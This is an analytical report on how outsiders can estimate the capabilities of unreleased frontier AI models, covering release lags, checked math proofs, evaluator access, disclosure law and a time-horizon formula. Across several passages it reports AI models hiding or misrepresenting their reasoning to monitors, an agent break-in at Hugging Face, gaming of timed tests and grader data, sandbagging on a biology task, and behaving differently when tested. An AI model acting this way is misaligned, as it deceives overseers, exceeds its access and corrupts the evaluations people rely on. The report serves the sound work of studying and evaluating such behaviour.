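*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

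The employees worried most about controlling the models. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If that is right, more testing may not be enough to make a model ready, because the tests become less trustworthy. Insiders disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed.

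OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Delaying training postpones the capability itself, so it slows the frontier without adding to the release lag.

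Neither reply disputes that stronger models exist or says how much stronger they are. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources and on public signs such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a research version of Claude. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, so the claim is unlikely to come from one or two unhappy employees. But people worried about a model have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't, so the article is better evidence that the concern exists than of how many employees share it.

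Mills gives no time lag, test score or name for the models, and doesn't say which public versions the sources were comparing them with. This omission matters because both companies released new versions that month. If the sources meant Fable 5.1, "far more powerful" could mean little more than Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9. The claim would be much bigger if they meant Fable 5.2.

The sources also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Their fear only makes sense if they think the companies might release these models anyway. So the article that provides the best evidence for a wide gap also suggests that companies are still under strong commercial pressure to close it.

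### What researchers have estimated

Few researchers have quantified the gap. The most specific estimate is from Buck and Anders, who think working at a frontier AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck also asked staff at AI companies, and their median answer was similar.

This figure differs somewhat from a release lag because it covers everything useful for AI safety that an employee learns, including training methods and how the company makes decisions, and because Buck already hears a good deal of industry news. Outsiders can also learn about a model well before they can use it. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began, and the public got a comparable model after 105 days. The 2.5-month estimate falls between the two, so it fits this case reasonably well.

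*AI Behind Closed Doors* collected examples rather than estimating an average. Besides GPT-4, it lists OpenAI's Voice Engine, a speech model finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. It also cites an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. These lags are long, but they date from before most of today's competition, and a search for known examples is more likely to find the striking ones.

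Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag the best public models by four months. That lag adds to the one between public and internal models, so if the best internal models are 105 days ahead of the public ones, open-weight models are seven or eight months behind the best internal models.

Better estimates would need dates that companies mostly don't have to publish. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that current rules require very little disclosure about internal use and mostly take effect when a company releases a system to outsiders. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It requires developers to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Even that schedule is slow compared with recent lags between internal use and release. If staff started using a model just after one report and the company released it 105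 days later, the next report would be due only about two weeks before the release.

### Is the gap widening?

The evidence on timing favors the view that competition has kept the gap between unreleased and public models to a few months. GPT-4 and o1 took seven to ten months to reach the public. Mythos Preview's capabilities took three and a half, even though Anthropic was unusually concerned about that model. The comparison is rough because the starting dates mark different events and 2026 has only one well-dated case.

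Buck and Anders also say the trend could reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, since that company would feel less pressure to release its best models. METR's November assessment suggests that Anthropic may be approaching the first part of that condition, but Anthropic hasn't behaved like a company that no longer needs to release models. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9.

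A company can release models often and still have newer ones that the public can't use. Anthropic's last three public releases in the Fable line came 84 and 69 days apart. If each model spent 105 days in internal use first, Anthropic would always have at least one newer model in internal use, and about a third of the time it would have two. The size of its lead would then depend on whether it was measured just before or just after a release.

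A short lag can also mean a large difference in capability. When Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, the best public Claude was Opus 4.6, which had come out the same month. Anthropic described the improvement as larger than in most of its previous releases. If progress has sped up since then, the same lag of three and a half months would mean an even larger difference. The employees who spoke to Mills could therefore be right about the size of the gap even if the lag hasn't grown.

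The lag would also miss models that are never released. Both companies now have such a model, GPT-6.1 and Model 2 respectively, although a later release may have matched each of them within weeks. The internal debate that Mills describes is about whether to go further and stop releasing frontier models altogether. Neither company had announced such a policy by early December.

The models in the November article existed by November 24, so if the lag is still 105 days, the public should have comparable models by about March 9, 2027. If it doesn't by then, the lag has grown since Mythos Preview.

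## What do public signals reveal about unreleased models?

Public signals can prove that an unreleased model has done something new, sometimes within days. They reveal much less about how often the model fails, how much the success cost, and whether a public model could have done the same. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal data can answer some of those questions, but they can't publish everything they learn. Counts of newly found software flaws and online rumors are weaker evidence than they seem.

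### Published results

On October 18, 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how long a wave can stay sharply focused. By the next day OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These dates come from a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The proof covers every dimension, while mathematicians had proved the conjecture only in two dimensions, in 2019.

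OpenAI published the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it calls such manuscripts "raw research data". So outsiders learned of this ability eight days after the proof existed, while Mythos Preview's abilities took 105 days to reach ordinary users.

Lean makes such results unusually good evidence, because a company can't get a bad proof past the checker and anyone can rerun the check. But the check covers only the statement given to Lean. On December 4, another internal OpenAI model run produced six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one exception,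 which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

The papers reach the main result by two routes, and Lean has checked only one. The other builds on work by the mathematician Kim Morrison, who was delighted by that route but joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!" So on December 5, an outsider could credit the model with one exotic sphere for certain and the rest only provisionally.

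#### Failures and costs

A proof contains no record of failed attempts, so readers depend on what the company chooses to publish about them. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI released on October 6, has the best figures. It presents results from an internal model and reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium product.

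Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. It covers 372 of the approximately 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had posed to the model, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

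If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each published result required about 11 attempts and 32 hours of computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. Including the failures would raise that to $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for an open problem in mathematics.

Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The difference between that and the later rate doesn't show that the model got worse, because a success rate depends on which problems are on the list. Growth in the number of published results is also weak evidence of progress, because the number of problems OpenAI tried may have grown just as fast. OpenAI published one famous result in May, ten in a later announcement and 372 in October.

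The effort behind the results of 2026 varied enormously:

| Result | Model | Known effort |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit-distance conjecture disproved (May) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Part of a test on a collection of Erdős problems |
| Weaknesses in two cryptographic methods (July) | Claude Mythos Preview | About $100,000 each |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | New internal OpenAI model | Millions of dollars and about 10,000 agents |
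| 372 open problems (October) | Internal OpenAI model | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture (November) | Non-public Anthropic model | Proof found on the third day of a run |

The September figures come from Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's October post links its internal model to the Navier–Stokes work, so the two rows probably describe the same model. If so, they differ mostly because of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing effort people use to get a model's best performance. OpenAI told reporters that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

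In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects systems in use. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reported that each attack cost about $100,000 and that the HAWK one took 60 hours. A government could easily spend that much, but a lone attacker probably couldn't. Without the price, readers might have assumed that anyone with access to the model could quickly do the same.

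#### How much people helped

People choose the problems, write the prompts and build the software around the model. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

The Navier–Stokes result led to a public dispute over where OpenAI got its research direction. OpenAI said it started the effort on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Axios, Buckmaster asked publicly whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. If it had, the model would still have done a great deal, but choosing a promising direction is a large part of research.

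*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how PSI found the proof using its own research system, which ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. The proof passed verification in the proof checker Lean. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he trusts the proof but does not know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it.

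We also can't be sure which model was used for the proof. PSI announced the proof on November 6 but had told Aaronson about it several weeks earlier. A "non-public" model at that time could have been Mythos 5.1, which vetted users already had, an early version of Mythos 5.2, which came out three days after the announcement, or a model that is still internal. The proof would be evidence of a gap that existed in December only if the model is still internal.

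A result missing from one lab's list doesn't show that another lab's model is better, because the models may have run for different lengths of time. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was not among OpenAI's October results and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. But PSI's run with Anthropic's model was still going on its third day, while OpenAI's successful attempts averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, so the difference could come from a better model or a longer effort.

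#### Whether a public model could do it too

A result from an unreleased model may not show that it is more capable than public models, because often nobody has tried them on the same problem. OpenAI announced ten results from GPT-6 Astra before the model was available. One was a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which are infinite structures that finite ones can't approximate in a certain way. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes a report that two public models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces.

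That test isn't entirely fair to Astra, because once OpenAI had announced the result, people knew that the problem could be solved and what the answer was. But the test still shows that part of Astra's apparent lead came from OpenAI being first to try. OpenAI also described its ten results as "a selection", so it presumably chose impressive ones.

Anthropic's finding about elliptic-curve seeds is harder to interpret. In 2000, the US standards body NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now secure much of the web. Their designers derived some of the parameters by scrambling starting numbers called seeds, as the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains, and those seeds apparently came from the National Security Agency without an explanation. Some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported on October 16 that an internal Claude model had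 traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

The reproduction shows where the seeds came from, but not whether the task needed an unreleased model. Human searchers had spent years looking for a joke phrase that an agency employee remembered, so a fresh guess may have mattered as much as superior skill. A fair test would be to ask the same question, without web access, of public models whose training ended before October 16.

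### Effects in the world

Skilled models should leave traces outside the company that built them, most clearly in computer security. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, which Krebs on Security reported was more than in any earlier full year.

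These totals combine the ability of the models with the number of people using them:

recorded flaws = searches × flaws found per search × share that people report and record

The total would double if twice as many teams used the same model, or if the same teams used a model twice as good. The number of searches clearly rose in 2026. Project Glasswing roughly quadrupled in size in June, and from September anyone with Fable 5.1 could search source code for flaws. Most of the surge could therefore come from models that customers already have, in which case it would be almost no evidence about unreleased models.

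VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly moved. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 out of 100,000. The increase doesn't prove that attackers have better models, because they have more published flaws to choose from.

VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4% were fixed, which mostly reflects how much time maintainers have. Still, a fix usually means that a maintainer agreed the flaw was real, so the 217 are firmer evidence of the model's skill than the thousands not yet fixed.

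Isolating a model's ability requires holding the amount of searching constant. Mozilla's comparison of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 on Firefox comes close, because the same team scanned the same software with both. A flaw's age is also slight evidence of ability. Many skilled people had the chance to notice the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw before Mythos Preview found it. But partners had access to the models in both examples. If only the developer uses a model, outsiders will seldom see the flaws it finds unless the developer reports them.

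Accidents can reveal what models can do without the selection problem that affects published results. For example, nobody at OpenAI chose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a showcase. But the incident gives only a rough idea of the agents' ability, because success also depends on how well the target was defended.

### Outside evaluators

The UK's AISI gets models from developers before release and runs its own tests on them, so its published results are good evidence of specific skills. METR's work inside Anthropic also covered data on unreleased models, so METR could estimate how fast the company's models were improving, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

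AISI's approach is closer to how outsiders have usually tested models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside testers have mostly worked through external interfaces before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testers until recently often got only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, says tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

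The timing also limits what these tests reveal about the frontier. If Mythos Preview is typical, testers who get a model two weeks before the public are testing one that the company's staff have used for about three months, and the staff may already have its successor.

#### OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements include rules on a secure workspace, conversations with employees, and waiting periods before publication.

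OpenAI's pilot gives outside evaluators less access than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot because OpenAI did it voluntarily, but said it did not meet Altman's commitment.

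Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could keep Apollo from firmly concluding whether the models would act against users. We know this partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. METR kept a similar right at Anthropic. Without such a right, a report of no problems could mean either that the evaluators found none or that they never got to look.

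Apollo's and Transluce's parts of the pilot concern whether models behave as intended, not how capable they are. Apollo's staff will see how OpenAI uses models internally and may learn a lot about the models' abilities, but they have not agreed to report on those abilities. For now, METR's work at Anthropic has no published equivalent at OpenAI or Google.

Redactions can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate a model. A company may remove a finding because it would help competitors, embarrass the company, or alarm a government, and the redaction looks the same in each case. A redaction alone therefore doesn't show that the model is more powerful than the published evidence suggests.

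### Developers' own documents

Companies know the most about their models, but they also have the most reasons to slant what they publish. They have reason to make a model look strong, because strong models attract customers, investors and researchers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. But since the June suspension, they also have reason to seem less dangerous. Crossing a threshold in its own safety rules can oblige a company to do expensive work, and a detailed account of a new ability shows rivals what is possible.

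Both pressures can shape a single document. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Two sentences later, it wrote that Fable 5, which has the same weights, "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". The second claim depends on the safeguards working, so it doesn't contradict the first. But the first makes Mythos 5 attractive to defenders, while the second reassured officials who had just taken Fable 5 offline.

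Safety documents for new models contain the most numbers, including scores with safeguards off, but companies usually publish them when the model comes out. Anthropic's August risk report was more useful here because it roughly bounded the abilities of the unreleased Model 2, which it described as better than Mythos 5, but by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6. The report was meant to judge whether the company's risks were acceptable, so any bias would probably make the model seem weaker. Consistent with this, METR complained that the report understated how much AI was speeding up research.

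Statements that go against a company's interests deserve more trust. OpenAI announced that its model had solved 372 problems but also disclosed that it had failed to solve thousands of others, though omitting the failures would have made the company look better. OpenAI also said it canceled GPT-6.1 because the model had behaved deceptively, when it could have blamed a scheduling problem.

### Legal disclosure

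The law requires companies to disclose some information about unreleased models, but mostly to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the strongest of the three main sets of rules on internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also send risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

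The public can read the framework but not the summaries, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law. A framework describes a company's procedures, so it won't reveal that a particular model exists or what it can do. Starting in 2027, the office must also publish an annual report on serious safety incidents, but the information in it will be anonymized and combined. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they describe the kind of material they removed and why.

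New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so developers had made no disclosures under it by early December 2026.

In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. The report has to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. Officials could learn a good deal about internal use from it, but only once the company wants to sell the model in Europe. Under the code, companies have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. A company may never have to report on a model it keeps internal, like Model 2.

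Securities law produced more revealing disclosures in 2026. Anthropic had to tell potential investors about material risks, and the public learned from its November filing that the company had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, which gives a company a reason to avoid both overstatement and understatement. However, the filing described expectations and contained no test results for an unreleased model.

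### Rumors

On June 21, 2026, a commentator posted that Anthropic had finished training a stronger Mythos model. Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, 72 days later. The post would probably have looked right even if the commentator had been guessing, so the release is only weak evidence that the commentator had a good source.

The post's prediction of a stronger model was very unlikely to be wrong. Anthropic was releasing models so often that the same prediction, made on any day between June and November, would have come true within 12 weeks. The company probably also had a newer model in internal use for most of that time.

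A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the match should change our minds. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that the commentator had inside knowledge. An insider would certainly have been right, and a guesser would have been right 90% of the time. The chance that the commentator was an insider then becomes:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 22%

If the post had named version 5.1 and the release date, and a guesser had only a 1% chance of getting both right, the same calculation would give 96%. Specific details make a rumor worth remembering only if the author posted them before the event and did not also post many other versions. People also tend to share the rumors that came true and forget the rest.

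The match is uncertain. A release date doesn't show when training ended, and the commentator could have heard about Model 2 instead, or about an early version of 5.1 that changed a lot before September.

Rumors can be more informative to people who know where they came from. OpenAI began spending millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes after its researchers heard that others had solved two Millennium problems. Those researchers could presumably judge their sources, unlike a stranger reading a post. A reporter can do some of that judging for readers, so the staff fears that Axios reported in November are better evidence than an anonymous post.

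### Ranking the signals

This ranking orders the signals by how much each should change an outsider's estimate of what unreleased models can do in general. A checked proof is more certain than any evaluator's report, but it covers only one problem, so reports from evaluators with internal data rank first.

| Rank | Signal | What it shows best | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside evaluators with internal data | General level and pace, including models nobody else can use | The company limits access and redacts findings |
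| 2 | Checked results with the number of attempts and the cost | An ability and roughly how often it works | The company chooses the problems |
| 3 | Checked results alone | That the ability exists | Failures stay hidden, and public models may be able to do the same |
| 4 | Developers' own documents | That a model exists and how it compares with others | The company gains from sounding stronger or safer |
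| 5 | Accidents during internal use | An ability the company did not choose to display | Success may be due to a poorly defended target |
| 6 | Legal disclosures | That a company has met, or expects to meet, a stated threshold | Most details go only to officials |
| 7 | Unnamed employees quoted by reporters | What some insiders believe | Worried people are more likely to talk, and figures are rare |
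| 8 | Counts of software flaws | The combined effect of models and the people using them | More searching looks like more ability |
| 9 | Anonymous rumors | Very little, unless they are specific and early | Vague claims come true by chance |

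## How can an outsider turn those signals into an estimate?

An outsider can estimate an unreleased model's capability by starting with the best public model that has a measured score and adding the progress its developer makes in the months before a release. If that lag is four months and time horizons grow at the rate METR has measured since 2023, the unreleased model's time horizon would be about twice as long as the public model's. In March 2026, this method would have underestimated Claude Mythos Preview by about three months of normal progress.

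The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the difference in question, along with the company, the date, the type of task and the success rate.
2. Find the best public model that has a measured score on that type of task.
3. Add the progress expected over the release lag.
4. If the public version blocks that type of task, start from a score with safeguards off instead.
5. Correct for elicitation, since the public score may not show the model's best performance.
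6. Compare the result with direct signals, such as evaluators' reports and checked proofs, and give the most reliable ones the most weight.
7. State a range.

The first step determines which of the others apply. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights and came out on the same day, so there is no lag between them, and adding four months of progress would be a mistake. The lag matters only for unreleased models. The date also matters, because each release shrinks the lead.

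### The formula

For time horizons, step 3 is a single line:

unreleased horizon = public horizon × 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Dividing the lag by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that fit into the lag. The table shows how many times longer the unreleased model's horizon would be:

| Release lag | Doubling time of 129 days | Doubling time of 64.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.4 | 1.9 |
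| 120 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 180 days | 2.6 | 6.9 |

The 129 days are close to the 131 that METR (2026) published in January. The last column is for progress twice as fast, which METR thought likely for Anthropic in November. Speed-ups of 1.3 or 3 times, which METR also considered possible, would give factors of 2.3 and 6.9 with a 120-day lag. Mythos Preview's 105-day lag gives a factor of 1.8 in the first column and 3.1 in the second.

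Halving the doubling time has the same effect on the estimate as doubling the lag. If an unreleased model turns out to be much better than expected, an outsider can't tell from its score alone whether the lag was longer or the company was progressing faster.

#### Which input matters most

The starting horizon usually affects the estimate most. With a 120-day lag and a 129-day doubling time, overstating the starting horizon by 10% overstates the result by 10%, while overstating the lag by 10% overstates the result by only 7%. The starting horizon is also the least certain input for recent models. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom,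 whereas the largest factor in the table is only five times the smallest.

An estimate in hours also holds only for the tasks behind its starting figure. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a different set of machine-learning tasks and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. But its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's 4.3. For a 120-day lag, the two doubling times give factors of 1.8 and 1.9, so the estimate that an unreleased model is "about twice as far along" holds on both sets of tasks.

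For estimating only how many times better the unreleased model is, uncertainty about the lag matters more than uncertainty about the doubling time. A 10% error in either has a similar effect, but the plausible lags differ by a factor of three, while the two doubling times in the table differ by a factor of two.

### The same sum for a capability index

An index rises along a straight line when time horizons grow exponentially, so the lag adds to the score instead of multiplying it:

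unreleased score = public score + yearly gain × (lag ÷ 365)

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A lag of 120 days therefore adds 0.18 units, or about a sixth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By their conversion, a gain of 0.18 units multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.18), or about 1.9, the same as in the table. If progress is twice as fast, the lag adds 0.36 units.

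A gain of 0.18 units is nearly the whole gap between the best and tenth-best models, which were about 0.2 units apart when Ho and colleagues published their paper in late 2025. An unreleased model with a four-month lead would therefore be about as far ahead of the best public model as that model was ahead of the tenth-best. Someone who starts from the fifth-best model because it has a convenient score could easily underestimate the lead by half.

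### Correcting for safeguards

In a domain that a model's public version blocks, its score mostly reflects the fallback model. On ExploitBench in June, Fable 5 effectively scored 40%, the score of its fallback, Opus 4.8, while the same Fable 5 weights scored 78% with safeguards off.

Suppose an outsider estimated the score of Anthropic's next internal model by starting from the 40%. Four months of progress would raise the score to 44% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and to 53% on one with a slope of 3. Both scores are far below what the released weights could already do. Starting from 78% instead gives 81% with a slope of 1 and 86% with a slope of 3.

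An estimate for ordinary programming needs no correction, because the classifiers rarely intervene there. An estimate for a blocked domain is best treated as a minimum if nobody has published a score with safeguards off.

### Correcting for elicitation

Sometimes a model scores badly because it stops too soon. When Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 averaged a 32.64-fold speed-up, compared with 50.67-fold for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. An estimate based on Opus 4.8's average would probably be about a third too low.

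The drop became clear only because Anthropic had found a bug in the test. Earlier runs used whichever type of processor was available, which affected the timing. Opus 4.8's score would have looked almost unchanged from the 34.77 originally published for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic tried prompting Mythos 5 to keep going on ExploitBench whenever it stopped before the 300-turn limit without full success. This raised the mean from 10.44 to 10.75 completed steps out of 16, an improvement of only 3%.

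A better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, can help much more. Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up a small, specialized program. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, a newer generation of model, made it 399 times faster with the standard scaffold. On this test, the experimental scaffold improved Opus 4.6's result slightly more than switching to the newer model did.

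No standard correction fits both a 3% gain and a more than twofold one. The safest approach is to compare models tested with the same scaffold and budget, and to raise the top of the range if the public score came from a basic setup. It also helps to know whether the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance. METR, for example, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then tests the model on a separate, larger set so that the tuning can't simply fit the scored tasks.

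Scores can also be too high. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview moved the real work outside the part of the program that the test was timing. In another, it found the data the grader used and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded invalid attempts, and its staff checked every attempt that produced a top score. If a new model's record score hasn't been reviewed this way, an outsider needs to adjust it downward.

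#### When a model notices the test

Models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. If a model behaves better than usual, the developer's safety results look too good. If it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, an outsider would underestimate the capability of both that model and its successor.

To judge whether a model has noticed it is being tested, evaluators read its written reasoning for any mention of a test, ask it afterward how realistic the situation seemed, and examine its internal activity for patterns that distinguish tests from real work. Anthropic used all three methods on Mythos 5, and the results agreed only weakly. By most of these measures, the model noticed least when Anthropic built the scenario from a real work session, so realistic tests are part of the solution to models noticing.

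A more direct check is to weaken an internal pattern linked to noticing and see whether the behavior changes. Anthropic tried this with three such patterns across 200 scenarios. Weakening one of them clearly increased misbehavior, while weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. The experiment measured behavior, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 was hiding any ability.

To check for hidden ability, evaluators can test a version of the model without trained refusals and look for signs of deliberate failure. Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher reviewed the nine it flagged. In two, the model's reasoning showed that it intended to hold back on part of a biology task. In six, it considered refusing but then made a real effort, and in the last it decided not to game a benchmark.

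Nine cases out of 2,440 give no sign of large hidden abilities. But the grader was closely related to the model it graded and might have missed the same things. That is a reason to raise the top of the range a little without changing the middle.

### Checking the result and stating a range

Most direct signals set a minimum for an estimate of a model's ability. A checked proof, for example, shows that the model is at least good enough to produce it. Maximums are rarer, because an evaluator has to see the model fail despite good elicitation. METR offered a rough maximum in June, when it judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks.

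To illustrate the full calculation, we can estimate the 50% time horizon on software tasks of the best unreleased model on December 5, 2026. The best public model with a measured time horizon is GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 67 days later and is probably better, but it has no published time horizon. The calculation therefore has to add progress for those 67 days first, and then for the lag.

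With Mythos Preview's lag of 105 days, the total is 172 days. At a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.5, from 40 hours to about 100. A lag of 60 days gives about 80 hours, and a lag of 180 days with a halved doubling time gives about 570 hours. The range is 80 to 570 hours, or 2 to 14 working weeks, before allowing for error in the initial 40-hour figure.

The central estimate should be near the bottom of that range, at about 100 hours, because the evidence that the doubling time has halved comes from one company and time-horizon measurements haven't confirmed it.

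### A test on Mythos Preview

Anyone can check the procedure against a past case. Suppose an outsider in March 2026 wanted to estimate how capable Anthropic's best internal model was. The best measured public model was Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours. The outsider couldn't have known the true lag, because Anthropic didn't disclose until April 7 when internal use had begun. A lag of 60 to 180 days would have been a reasonable guess.

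| Measure | Estimate for a 120-day lag (60 to 180 days) | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 23 hours (17–32) | At least 16 hours |
| 80% time horizon | About 2 hours (1.5–3) | 3.1 hours |
| Gain over Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index | 4.5 points (2.2–6.7) | About 8 points |
| Speed-up of language-model training | 80-fold (50–130) | 61-fold |

The first row hardly tests the procedure, because "at least 16 hours" would fit a horizon of 17 hours or 170. The 80% horizon is a better test because METR could still measure it, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* forecast before the result came out. The best public models had 80% horizons of a little over an hour that spring, so the procedure predicts about two hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the estimate was about a third too low.

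On Anthropic's index, the company's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Extending that trend to April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have underestimated Mythos Preview's score by 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

Adding a lag of 120 days to Opus 4.6's release date improves the estimate, because April 7 was only 61 days after that release. The estimate is still 3.6 points too low, which is just over three months of progress. Even a 180-day lag would not have been enough. An outsider who assumed that progress had doubled would have come closest, predicting a gain of 8.9 points, but in March there was little evidence for that assumption.

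On the training test, by contrast, Mythos Preview scored below the trend. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the speed-up had doubled about every 87 days, according to the corrected scores that Anthropic published in June. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have reached an 80-fold speed-up, but it reached 61-fold. So the jump on the general index didn't carry over to this AI research task.

#### How large was the jump?

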